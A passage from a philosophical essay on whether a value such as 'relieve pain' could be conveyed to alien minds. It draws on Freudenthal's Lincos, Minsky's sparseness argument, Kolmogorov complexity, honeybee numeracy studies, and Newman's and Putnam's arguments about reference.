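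Human readers have chosen different translations. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, gives "correct" and "incorrect". "Correct" fits perfectly there because the survey's version of the exchange leaves out the answer 10/4.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Freudenthal what it would take to prove that someone had read a lost language such as Etruscan correctly. Lederberg himself could suggest little more than checking the reading for inconsistencies. Every meaning in the table passes that test until the reader reaches the right dialogue. Freudenthal (1970) replied that Etruscan texts concern an unfamiliar religion, whereas he had designed Lincos to be understood. He said that he had often shown Lincos texts to people at conferences and that they had always deciphered them, but he admitted that this was not a well-controlled experiment. These people had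 also spent years in classrooms, so they would have recognized a teacher correcting a pupil.

Latronico thinks the dialogues depend on this sort of familiarity. He finds four kinds of speech that are marked Mal in Lincos: false statements, uninformative answers, unclear answers, and remarks that nobody asked for. Freudenthal's speakers also reject Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, as bad but not false. According to Latronico, these cases are alike only in that each breaks a rule of cooperative conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described such rules in 1975, fifteen years after *Lincos*, saying that speakers should be truthful, clear, brief and relevant. A receiver that could handle symbols but had never conversed with anyone would see several unrelated faults with the same label.

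A receiver that takes the trouble to decode a broadcast probably knows what it is to inform someone, so requiring that knowledge may not be asking much. The larger difficulty is that the receiver learns only what is good and bad in conversation. By the standard of these dialogues, a doctor who tells a frightened patient a comforting lie does something bad, and a torturer who answers questions truthfully and briefly does something good.

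### Promises, duties and games

The later dialogues go beyond right and wrong answers. A speaker refuses to reply and says he doesn't want to, which introduces wishing. Two speakers promise each other to do something, and a third states that they are therefore obliged to do it. Someone urges a liar to speak the truth. Freudenthal also distinguishes what is allowed from what is polite. Saying "I want you to do this" is allowed, but "May I ask you to do this?" is more polite.

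Freudenthal ends the chapter with games, which bring duty, desire and power into conflict. In one, two players say "one" or "two" at the same moment, and one of them, Ha, wins if the numbers match. In another, two of three players form an alliance, and the third tries to break it by offering one of them a better deal. The loser pays a forfeit. A receiver can learn from these games that speakers prefer some outcomes to others and will give something up to get them.

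Latronico describes the result as "a sort of simplified formal ethical system". This system would help the receiver interpret the formula for "relieve pain", in which the symbol O stands for "it ought to be the case that". After this chapter, the receiver has at least one example of what O means, which is that speakers must do what they have promised. But a sender who values the relief of pain thinks it matters even if no one has promised it. The liar's duty to tell the truth is a better example because it does not seem to rest on a promise, though it is also a duty about speech.

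Freudenthal believed that his dialogues could already convey some of the emotions behind behavior. In one scene, a speaker tells another something, notices that a third may have overheard, and asks the third to forget it. The third agrees to try, but says that the things one wants to forget are the hardest to forget. A human reader will probably sense embarrassment, but no one in the scene mentions it, and a receiver that had never been embarrassed might take this for a conversation about memory.

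### Why Freudenthal showed conduct instead of defining it

A definition has to use words that the receiver already understands. At the start of Freudenthal's third chapter, the receiver knows only words for numbers, logic and time, and nobody knows how to define "good" with them. Bassi adds that human behavior does not follow general rules that could be written down, so Freudenthal shows examples of behavior and lets the receiver infer rules if it can. This is slow, and Freudenthal needed several hundred pages to introduce about two hundred words outside mathematics and logic.

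It also made Lincos less formal. The speakers abbreviate, leave things out, and quote one another only approximately. The receiver increasingly needs context to understand a sentence. Questions with "why" or "whether" have the same form as statements. No mechanical procedure can determine which expressions are meaningful, and Freudenthal accepted this because he had designed Lincos for people who know what they are saying.

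The clearest example is how he teaches the word for perceiving, which Latronico works through in detail. The receiver has by then learned a word for "know", but only from cases in which one speaker tells another the answer to a question. From these it could extract a rule:

If Ha knows the answer, then someone told Ha the answer.

Now there is a noise. Ha asks what happened, and Hb describes the noise correctly. Hb says that nobody had told him, but that he knew all the same, because he *perceived* it. This contradicts the rule. A computer that treated the rule as part of the meaning of "know" would reject Hb's statement, or conclude that "perceive" means saying something false about an event. The receiver should instead reason that the sender already has a word for "false", does not waste words, and knows the language better than a beginner does. It should then change the rule:

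If Ha knows the answer, then someone told Ha the answer or Ha perceived it.

The receiver cannot tell from the logic alone that it should revise the rule instead of rejecting the sentence, so it must again consider what the sender is trying to do.

Bassi concludes that communication and formalization tend to exclude each other. Bassi quotes a 1974 passage in which Freudenthal came close to saying the same: a writer should formalize as much as the problem allows, and can choose full formalization if "nothing has to be communicated". Latronico goes further and finds Lincos as ambiguous, imprecise and inconsistent as any ordinary language.

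Their argument is convincing about teaching a language but weaker about using one. Latronico grants in a footnote that the inconsistencies arise from using Lincos to communicate, and would matter little to a formal language that only recorded scientific knowledge. So a sender could still teach the words by other means and then state a value in exact logic. But those means would include short plays that the receiver has to interpret, so formal language alone would not have specified the value.

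Shells and Pebbles traces Freudenthal's choices to his mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who distrusted language. Brouwer thought a speaker can only prompt listeners to form their own thought, which may not match the speaker's. "Only an understanding that already exists, can be accompanied by language", he wrote in 1905. Latronico comes close to this view when he describes Lincos as a vocabulary for things the receiver must already know. Such a vocabulary may be good enough for Ben and Mal, because any mind that pursues goals probably distinguishes success from failure, but it is much less adequate for pain.

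### Altruism in a logic that machines can check

Alexander Ollongren, a computer scientist at Leiden University, later designed a new Lincos that put formality first. In *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI*, Ollongren and Vakoch (2004) propose sending a large text in a human language with annotations in the new Lincos that spell out the text's logic. They hoped that if both were long enough, a receiver could use each to interpret the other. The annotations use constructive logic, in which asserting something means having a proof of it. Ollongren's *On Modalities in Lingua Cosmica Logica* identifies the system as the Calculus of Constructions with Induction, which belongs to the same family as the logic behind the proof assistant Lean, so a receiver could have a machine check every inference.

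Leiden University's *Alexander Ollongren*, a staff page, lists a 2013 chapter in which he applied this approach to altruism. He wanted to settle on a suitable description of human altruism first and then encode it. A very simple definition in this spirit, much cruder than anything a real message would use, might be:

Altruistic(a, b, x) := Does(a, x) ∧ Costs(x, a) ∧ Helps(x, b)

An agent a behaves altruistically toward b by doing x if x costs a something and helps b. If an act is altruistic, a proof checker can derive that it costs the person who does it. But suppose the receiver takes the terms Costs to mean "helps" and Helps to mean "costs". The checker will accept the same proofs, although the definition now describes people who gain at the expense of others. Only something outside the definition, such as the accompanying text, could correct the mistake, and the receiver would have to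 understand that text first.

Exact logic would be more useful if the receiver already understood the words. The formula in the first section allowed someone to end a being's pain by killing it. A sender could add a clause requiring that the being stay alive and conscious, and the receiver could check what follows from the longer formula. This would improve the instruction, but it wouldn't help the receiver learn what pain is.

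### Altruism as a pattern in nature

Vakoch looked for a link to the world in biology. Vakoch and Matessa (2011), in *An algorithmic approach to communicating reciprocal altruism in interstellar messages*, chose altruism because it describes an important class of behavior, in humans and other species, and because mathematics and physics can model it. Earlier research on such messages had dealt with altruism toward close relatives. Biologists have a short rule for that case, which says that helping a relative can spread through a population if

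r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely related the two are (one half for full siblings). Natural selection therefore favors giving up one offspring if a full sibling gains more than two as a result. A message could convey this well because a receiver can count offspring and does not have to guess what "cost" means.

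But offspring are a poor measure of pain. Bacteria can satisfy the rule, presumably without feeling anything, and relieving the pain of an old man who will have no more children produces no benefit under the rule. The rule also describes what evolution favors, not what anyone ought to do. A receiver could learn from it that some creatures on Earth help their relatives without learning that the sender approves. To express approval, the sender would need something like Freudenthal's Ben.

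Vakoch and Matessa wanted to explain reciprocal altruism through analogies with astrophysical events, which both sides can observe. In reciprocal altruism, one party makes a short-term sacrifice for another and may benefit from a favor in return. A sender might, for example, use a close pair of stars. One star swells and loses gas to its companion, and in some pairs the companion later loses gas in the other direction. This resembles giving and returning a favor, but losing gas is not a sacrifice for a star, and a receiver that had no other idea of sacrifice could conclude that the message was about gas.

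Even if a receiver understood reciprocity, that might not give it a reason to help the sender. Returning a favor across interstellar distances takes centuries or millennia, and there may never be a reply. Kin selection does not apply either, since sender and receiver are not relatives. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, conclude that neither kind of altruism is well suited to interstellar communication.

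### An ethics that survival might require

The sender's task would be much easier if the receiver already shared some of the sender's values, because the message would then only have to label them. In *Counting on Beauty*, Lemarchand (2008) gives a reason to expect this. He argues that a civilization with advanced science and poor morals is unstable and will destroy itself within about 100,000 to a million years. Those that last long enough for an interstellar dialogue must therefore have learned to live together peacefully, and they might extend that attitude to other planets. He expects them to help other species develop their potential, following a "Principle of Universal Fraternity", and to withhold dangerous knowledge from young civilizations like ours.

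The first half of this argument is plausible for a species of competing individuals with powerful weapons. A single planet-wide mind, or a species whose members never fought, could survive without the morals Lemarchand has in mind. The second half is weaker, because a species may keep peace among its own members out of fear of retaliation, and a distant planet cannot retaliate. *The Dangers of First Contact* questions whether advanced civilizations would be altruistic, and suggests that supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence assumed they would be because of their own Western liberal values.

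Even if Lemarchand is right, a society can survive for a long time while ignoring a great deal of pain, as long as its people don't destroy one another. For example, when surgeons operated on Jeffrey Lawson without anesthetic in 1985, their society had possessed nuclear weapons for forty years without destroying itself.

The message Lemarchand designed is about beauty. He and Jon Lomberg argued in 1996 that symmetry and certain proportions might appeal to minds everywhere. The signal opens with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each is the sum of the two before it, and continues with 2,986,128 on-off pulses. That number is the product of three consecutive Fibonacci numbers, 89 × 144 × 233, so the pulses can fill a block in which the ratio of each side to the next longer one is close to the golden section, about 0.618. A competent receiver could recover the block and the ratio but would not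 learn from them that the sender finds the ratio beautiful.

### Putting pain on the stage

A sender could probably get furthest in conveying "relieve pain" by writing more dialogues for Freudenthal's speakers. In one, Hb perceives something that Ha does not, calls it Mal, says that he wants it to stop, and offers to pay Ha a forfeit if Ha can stop it. Ha does something, Hb reports that it has stopped, and Hc calls Ha's action Ben. In another, Ha stops it by ending Hb's existence, and Hc calls that action Mal. Lincos already defines a person's existence as the period in which that person could have observed anything. Freudenthal's fourth chapter introduces bodies and collisions, so later dialogues could have something heavy strike Hb just before he complains.

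This would convey much of the value. The receiver could learn that speakers want to be rid of certain states, and that other speakers approve of those who help. But Hb might just as well be hungry, frightened, itching or bored. The collisions would narrow the meaning to injury, but would then suggest that Isabel Jordan, whose doctors could find no physical source for her pain, was not in pain. The dialogues also depend on Hb being able to say what is wrong. Jeffrey Lawson could not do that, and neither can Ba, a character Freudenthal uses to introduce animals, who can observe events but makes only unintelligible sounds.

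A receiver that did not feel pain would have more trouble. In *Communicating With Aliens*, McConnell (2021) asks how one would explain sweetness to someone who cannot taste it. A sender could link the word to a diagram of a sugar molecule, but the receiver might not see the connection. He expects fear and hunger to be about as difficult to explain. As a partial solution, he suggests that a receiver that knows the symbols for "opposite" and "greater in degree" can work out how unknown words relate without knowing what any of them means. It could learn that pain comes in degrees, that relief reduces it, and that speakers will give up more to end a worse pain.

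If the receiver had states that it tried to escape, it might recognize pain as something similar. Without them, it could still learn to predict when speakers will say Mal and what will make them stop saying it, and that might be enough to guide how it treats people like Hb. It would have much less evidence about a silent animal with a broken leg, because it could not easily tell whether the animal was more like Hb or a broken machine.

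## Whether another mind would share our mathematics

The dialogues in Lincos work only for a receiver that can check the arithmetic. One that did not know that 5/2 solves 2x = 5 could not guess what the word *Ben* means. At a 1971 conference on communicating with extraterrestrial intelligence, the historian William McNeill doubted that people could understand an alien signal. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that McNeill had overlooked mathematics, "a natural language" that both sides would probably have. McNeill was unconvinced, but Whyte, in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, reports that most participants sided with Crick.

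### What a radio telescope requires

The usual argument for Crick's view starts from the equipment needed to communicate. Jill Tarter, a longtime director at the SETI Institute, wrote that astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence in practice define it as the ability to build a transmitter, because that is what they can detect. A civilization that can receive a message probably has similar equipment, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a large antenna without geometry. Lev Gindilis, a Soviet astronomer, told the 1971 conference that sender and receiver are playing a cooperative game in which neither knows the other's strategy. But the physical properties of the space between them favor some wavelengths for both, so each can work out which wavelengths the other is likely to use.

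Whyte mentions a possible exception, a creature that sees radio waves as humans see light and may never have taken an interest in numbers. A more serious gap is that having the equipment guarantees knowledge only of the mathematics needed to build it. Designing an antenna involves lengths, angles and waves, but not obviously prime numbers or formal logic. Vakoch (2015), in *Communicating with the other*, also asks whether other civilizations might have mathematics and science that explain the universe perfectly well without corresponding to ours.

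### Minsky's search through small machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gives a reason to expect other minds to share our arithmetic, and his argument does not depend on radio. He thought that every evolving mind searches through possible ideas, starting with fairly simple ones. His sparseness principle is that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. Minds that start from simple processes should therefore find the same arithmetic, because nothing else that simple resembles it.

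Minsky based this partly on an experiment with Turing machines, which are very simple model computers. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A finite list of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and what internal state it enters next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list every machine and see what each one did. They did not get far, because the number of machines grows exponentially. Under one common convention, there are 64 machines with two symbols and one state, 20,736 with two states, and more than 16 million with three.

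Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, which was to make a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Two rules are enough for this:

1. On a stroke, move right.
2. On a blank, write a stroke.

Minsky called these counting machines "A-machines" and considered them the beginnings of arithmetic. He thought a machine that counted in a similar but different way would have to be so much more complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first.

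Minsky also tried to make a small change to arithmetic and found that he couldn't keep it small. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0, and 4 + 5 would be 3. This is arithmetic modulo 6, similar to the modulo 5 reading that fits McConnell's eight lines. Minsky dismisses such systems as useless for keeping track of real things, and he is right when the modulus is this small, because six goats would count as none. But computer hardware uses a very large modulus, which avoids this problem, so a system close to ordinary arithmetic can be quite useful.

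His other example also deserves caution. As a schoolboy he spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and came to believe that no such system exists. He allows that the complex numbers have, in effect, four signs. In the same sense, the Eisenstein integers have three. Their signs correspond to steps in three directions, 120 degrees apart, so that one step in each direction leads back to the start. They can be added and multiplied consistently, but they have no order from smaller to larger that fits their arithmetic, so they could not replace ordinary numbers for counting. Minsky looked for a system similar to arithmetic and missed one, which makes it harder to trust an impression that no such systems exist.

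Sparseness would also help with "quus", the operation that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 otherwise. Minsky argues that when two people could mean different things by a word without noticing, one meaning will probably be far more complicated, so both people will have built the simpler one first. This is a reason to expect that a receiver will add, provided sender and receiver find the same things simple. It doesn't answer Kripke's question of what makes it true that someone means plus.

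### How far two minds must agree on what is simple

Mathematicians have an exact measure of simplicity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Here U is the programming language. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it.

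The measure depends on the language. In one that has addition built in, quus needs a longer program than plus, something like "if x and y are both below 57, then x + y, else 5". In a language with quus built in but not plus, a programmer might have to construct plus from other operations, and it could come out longer. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two languages U and V in which one can write every possible program, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

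|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

Since c is the same for every x, it hardly matters for very complex objects. If c is 10,000 bits, two minds will agree on the complexity of a billion-bit object to within 0.001%. The theorem guarantees much less about simple ideas. Suppose two readings of a symbol both fit a message. If one reading is simpler in the sender's language by more than 2c, it must also be simpler in the receiver's. If the gap is smaller, the order can reverse. Plus is probably simpler than quus by some dozens of bits, far fewer than 20,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out that an alien would find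 quus simpler.

A long message can partly make up for this. An idealized receiver could predict each symbol by a weighted vote of all programs, where a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length and drops to zero for good once it predicts wrongly. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the message never loses its weight, so a receiver for which that program is K bits long makes at most K mistakes. An unfamiliar language adds at most c to this number. But no real machine can run all programs, and a receiver that predicts the message perfectly may still get a sum wrong if the sender never transmitted it.

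The practical question is how large c is. Two simple languages can have short interpreters for each other, so Minsky's argument is fairly strong for minds built up from small processes, at least for counting. But a human brain is not a simple language, and Minsky warned that people are poor judges of which of their ideas are simple, because much of what they find easy depends on very complex machinery in the brain. He wrote that standing on two feet feels easy, but some aliens might find it astonishing.

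### What honeybees can do with numbers

If simple arithmetic is easy to find, very different animals should be able to acquire it. The ancestors of bees and humans separated more than 600 million years ago, and a bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes how 14 honeybees were trained in a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance, a bee saw a card with one to five shapes. If the shapes were blue, she had to fly to the display with one more shape, and if they were yellow, to the one with one fewer. She got sugar water for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one.

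After three yellow shapes, for example, the correct display had two, and the incorrect one could have one, three or four. A bee that always chose the smaller number, or the display most like the first card, would often have been wrong. Across 100 trials, the bees' average success rose from 50 percent, which is chance, to about 80 percent. The researchers found no consistent moment when the bees suddenly improved, although they had expected each bee to do so when she grasped the rule.

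Other scientists doubt that bees use number at all. The review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* reports that Shaki and Fischer found the tests in such studies too easy to demonstrate arithmetic. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) trained 20 bees on a simpler task. Half learned to choose the display with more shapes, and half the display with fewer. More shapes usually have a longer total outline, so the researchers then offered three shapes with a short total outline and two with a long one. Bees trained to choose more shapes picked the three only about 35 percent of the time. A simulated network of nine neurons, with no representation of number, could reproduce behavior that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of number sense.

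Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues replied to part of this criticism in *Stimuli that fit* (2026). Their group includes the researchers who ran the arithmetic study. The reply concerns spatial frequency, a measure of how finely light and dark areas alternate in an image. They argue that earlier analyses left out the coarse patterns on which bees' vision depends, and conclude that, with these included, the bees were responding to number. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Zanon says that "what remains is actual sensitivity to number". The correction weakens one rival explanation. But MaBouDi's displays also differed in outline length, and recalculating spatial frequency would not by itself explain why the bees in that study preferred two shapes to three.

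Howard, Dyer and Greentree, who took part in the bee experiments, argue in the journal *Leonardo* that bees can stand in for aliens, and that mathematics could therefore be the basis of a universal language. In *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, their summary for Monash Lens, they note that adding and subtracting one would in theory be enough to represent every natural number. Minsky's small machines did this too. Yet the bees in the maze started from at most five shapes, and Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013) found in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* that none of the insects tested by then could distinguish quantities above four. A mind that can add one may not understand that it could keep adding one forever, and Lincos needs a receiver that understands this.

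The experimenters also knew that bees like sugar and dislike quinine, and they used those preferences to teach arithmetic. An interstellar sender lacks this advantage and wants to use arithmetic to convey preferences.

### Truth without use

Rescher argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that the science a species develops depends on its physical constitution and its culture, so humans could not understand the science of remote aliens. According to *Xenology*, Gindilis also suggested that there might be "nonintersecting systems of knowledge", despite what he had said about the radio link. A defender of Crick can reply that any two theories that correctly predict the light of hydrogen must predict the same spectral lines, however different their concepts, so the lines would still serve as an anchor. Busch's message would be more vulnerable because it starts from the masses of the proton and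 the electron, and a receiver whose physics had no particles would not recognize the ratio of their masses. Rescher's argument therefore casts more doubt on the later physics lessons than on counting.

De Bruin (2001), in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, criticizes the idea that mathematics itself is a universal language. He accepts that mathematical statements are true everywhere. But a sender needs the receiver to use those statements, and people developed their mathematics to suit their activities, such as sharing out nuts or dividing land. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined people who price timber by the area it covers instead of its volume, so the same logs would cost more when spread out. De Bruin argues that our mathematics would not arise in a world sufficiently different from ours.

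The timber sellers are a weak example, because they still measure an area and multiply it by a price. They use the same arithmetic as we do, but apply it to something we would not. De Bruin grants that the fictional cultures may not hold up under close inspection, since each small difference seems to require many others. His point applies better to a mind that never has to deal with separate, lasting things, perhaps one like the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which he mentions. Minsky would say that such a mind could not learn much, because a mind has to recognize the same thing twice to use past experience. That is plausible for minds that have to solve practical problems, though it may not cover every possible mind.

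De Bruin's second argument concerns interpretation. He considers a two-part message. The first part sets out a logic with symbols for "planet" and "star". The receiver is supposed to learn these symbols by applying the logic to its own planetary system, then read the second part, which describes ours. But the receiver has to know that the first part is a key, and that it should look at its planets and not at a helium atom, for example. That takes a further key, which needs another key, and so on. Saint-Gelais made a similar argument about pictures.

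Because of the regress, no message is guaranteed to be understood, but a receiver can still understand one. Reddick had no key to Busch's message, but she guessed which strings were brackets. The rest of the message then made sense, which was good evidence that she had guessed correctly. De Bruin says that people understand sentences because they have learned to use their language, and a receiver that tries readings and drops those that fail is learning in a limited way. The receiver still needs a first guess close to the right one. Reddick could rely on her human education for that guess, but an alien would have to rely on something like Minsky's sparseness.

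### Prime numbers with a different history

Whyte's own objection applies even to aliens who are almost exactly like us. It relies on open texture, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. A concept has open texture if a case could arise in which nothing in the concept settles whether it applies. Waismann's example is a cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. People would have to decide whether to keep calling it a cat.

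Waismann thought mathematical concepts were mostly free of open texture, the possibility of cases that a concept's definition doesn't settle, but Whyte argues that "prime number" was not. Euclid defined a prime as a number that only the unit measures, which leaves it unclear whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians eventually excluded it, mainly because that made important theorems neater to state, and the modern definition became universal only in the early twentieth century. Aliens could have made other decisions. Whyte imagines a planet whose mathematicians first studied twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. When they later noticed numbers like 23, which has no twin, they voted not to call them prime. The Arecibo message has 23 × 73 digits, so its length would not stand out on this planet as the product of two primes.

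Mathematicians on another planet might use the word "prime" for many more things than we do, including primes among the complex numbers. In their usage, 73 would not be prime in every sense, because it equals (8 + 3i)(8 − 3i), where i is the square root of −1. Radio astronomers there would see so many kinds of prime factors in any signal that they might ignore the ones that mattered.

Whyte agrees that the inhabitants of the first planet could factor 1,679 and would lack only the hint that it was worth trying. But however anyone defines a prime, the number divides evenly only by 1, 23, 73 and itself, so a computer that tried arranging the message in every possible rectangle would quickly find the two useful ones. A more careful sender would not rely on the receiver's concept of a prime. If the sender taught "prime" by examples, as Lincos does, a receiver from the first planet would see 2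 and 23 on the list, neither of which has a twin, and realize that the sender meant something broader. Whyte's objection is a good reason not to make a message depend on a single concept, but a sender of mathematics can correct for it with more examples.

### Bodies, infinity and the natural numbers

The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez trace mathematics to the human body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people understand arithmetic through metaphors drawn from physical activities such as collecting objects, building things from parts, measuring with a stick and walking along a path. If they are right, a creature with a very different body might have different metaphors and perhaps a different mathematics.

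But each of these activities leads to the same sums. Two steps followed by three steps make five, and so do two pebbles and three pebbles. A creature that could move but not grasp could learn addition from paths, as a child learns it from pebbles. The theory gives more reason to doubt that another mind would share our idea of infinity, because nobody has ever collected infinitely many objects or walked to the end of an infinite path. Lakoff and Núñez think people imagine infinity as the final result of a process that has no end. Vakoch sees potential problems in Freudenthal's early use of infinity, and proposes introducing three-dimensional space and motion instead, as a foundation for describing human behavior.

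In *On the Universality of Human Mathematics*, Carl DeVito, a mathematician who designed a language for messages to aliens, says he believes that the natural numbers exist independently of people but that the rest of mathematics may exist only in human minds. The rest can still be built from the natural numbers. A fraction is a pair of them, and −3 can be the pair (2, 5), standing for 2 minus 5. DeVito therefore concludes that a sender could in principle explain all human mathematics to "any race whose members can count", even if aliens found much of it strange.

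A receiver would need more than the ability to count to share all of our mathematics. For example, a sender might construct the square root of 2 as the set of all positive fractions whose squares are less than 2. This set is infinite, so a receiver that could count but did not accept an endless process as complete would reject the construction. It could still follow a procedure that computes the square root to as many digits as anyone wanted, which would be enough for most messages about the physical world.

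### What a sender of values would gain

Minsky expected aliens to share more than arithmetic. He argued that every mind has limited time and cannot manage it without some concept of a goal. He also thought that utility, a measure of how much something is worth, might be common enough to allow discussions of trade. If so, a receiver would already have the idea of aiming for one outcome over another before it encountered the words Ben and Mal. But Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in so many ways.

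One defect of "relieve pain" is that it does not say what to do when beings compete for relief, and shared mathematics would help with this. Suppose a receiver can help either one being whose pain has an intensity of 9 or ten beings whose pain has an intensity of 2 each. A rule to remove the most total pain favors the ten, since 20 is more than 9, while a rule to relieve the worst pain first favors the one. A sender could state either rule exactly, and any receiver that could multiply and compare would reach the intended answer, provided it could find out how intense each being's pain was.

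For that, the receiver needs the concept of pain, which may make the constant c enormous. Pain seems simple to humans because their nervous systems produce it. A mind without such a nervous system might need a description of one. For scale, the human genome is about six billion bits at two bits per base, and it also needs a living cell and a womb to build a nervous system.

Open texture is also a bigger problem for pain than for primes. Waismann thought that all empirical concepts have it, and the pain association settled one such open question in 2020 when it added "resembling" to its definition. An alien with a similar concept might have settled it differently. The alien could discover from a list of primes that its concept of a prime differed from the sender's, because it can check for itself whether 23 has a twin, but it has no comparable way to check whether Isabel Jordan was in pain.

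## Why formal structure does not settle what symbols refer to

An alien that knew arithmetic and logic could work out how the symbols in a message relate to one another. But in 1928 M. H. A. Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, proved that a message describing only relations cannot fix what its symbols refer to, however long it is. This is true even of a message about people and their pains, although it seems unlikely that anything else could stand in exactly the relations described.

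### Newman's theorem

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) replied to Bertrand Russell's argument that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. Russell used "structure" to mean roughly what a blind person can learn about a painting from a description. He also wrote that "structure is what can be expressed by mathematical logic", so a receiver with only a message in logic would know only structure, which is all Russell thought anyone knows about the unperceived world.

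Two collections have the same structure if someone can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. In Newman's example, one collection is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and the other is a map with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of people who are acquainted. The group and the map have the same structure, even though knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

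Now suppose a message describes a structure W with n members. The theorem is that any collection of n things has this structure under some relation, and the proof is short:

1. Pair each thing in the collection with one member of W, in any way at all.
2. Let R be the relation that holds between two things exactly when their partners in W are related.
3. The pairing then matches R with the relation in W, so the collection has structure W under R.

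Four people might form a circle of acquaintances, in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A. Four pebbles in a bag have the same structure under the relation that links the first pebble to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth and the fourth to the first. The same reasoning applies to part of any larger collection. A receiver who learns only that some relation gives the world a certain structure therefore learns nothing except how many things there are.

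The relation among the pebbles seems contrived, and Newman considered whether Russell could exclude such cases. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But a non-fictitious relation is easy to find. Suppose four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and the message requires a relation that links a to each of the others and links no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is not fictitious. Russell could then have required an important relation, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they hold between. He also thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. He concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, and suggested closeness in space and time.

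### Two people and two stones

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later used a related argument against the view that there is one correct way in which words correspond to mind-independent things. The argument starts from the intended reading of a theory and shuffles which objects its words refer to. Button shows in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that very weak mathematics is enough to prove the theorem behind this argument.

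Imagine a world that contains only Ada, Tom, a flint and a slate. Ada is in pain and Tom helps her. Nothing else is in pain, and nothing else helps anything. The swapped reading exchanges Ada with the flint and Tom with the slate throughout:

| Symbol | Intended reading | Swapped reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Ada | the flint |
| t | Tom | the slate |
| f | the flint | Ada |
| s | the slate | Tom |
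| Pain | applies to Ada | applies to the flint |
| Helps | holds from Tom to Ada | holds from the slate to the flint |

The sentence Pain(a) is true on the intended reading because Ada is in pain. On the swapped reading, a names the flint and Pain applies to the flint, so the sentence is still true. Helps(t, a) is true on both readings, and Pain(f) is false on both. The general statement

∀x ( Pain(x) → ∃y Helps(y, x) )

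which means that everything in pain has something that helps it, also stays true.

Adding more sentences would not reveal the swap. Every simple sentence keeps its truth value because the swap changes names and predicates in the same way. More complex sentences keep theirs too, because words like "not" and "and" only combine truth values, and "every" and "some" still range over the same four things. For example, the sender might add ∀x (Stone(x) → ¬Pain(x)) to say that stones do not feel pain. The swap also changes what Stone refers to, so it now applies to Ada and Tom. Pain now applies to neither of them, so the new sentence is true as well.

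On the swapped reading, "relieve pain" is about the flint. What a receiver would do about the flint depends on how it extends the reading to later moments. It might take Pain to mean "has been swapped with someone in pain". That misreading would be harmless, because the flint would stop having the property only when Ada's pain stopped, so the receiver would have to help Ada. Putnam built his own examples this way, so that sentences would keep their truth values in every possible situation.

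But suppose only the flint is wet, and the slate leans against it. Then Pain could mean "wet" and Helps could mean "leans against", and every sentence about the present would still be true. A receiver who read the message this way would dry the flint and leave Ada in pain. A message that described many moments would rule out "wet" as the meaning of Pain, unless the flint was wet whenever Ada was in pain. But it could not rule out a property that matched her pain throughout the period described and diverged from it afterwards.

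### Reading a planet as a set of numbers

Putnam's other argument uses the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, which Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem proved in the early twentieth century. It applies to first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over individual things, not over sets of them. If a list of first-order sentences is true of some infinite collection, it is also true of some collections of every infinite size, including collections no larger than the set of natural numbers.

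Georg Cantor proved that no list with a first entry, a second entry and so on can contain all the real numbers, and his result follows from certain first-order axioms. Yet those axioms are also true of some collection whose members do all fit in such a list. This is not a contradiction, because within that collection, "there is no list" means only that the collection does not have such a list among its own members.

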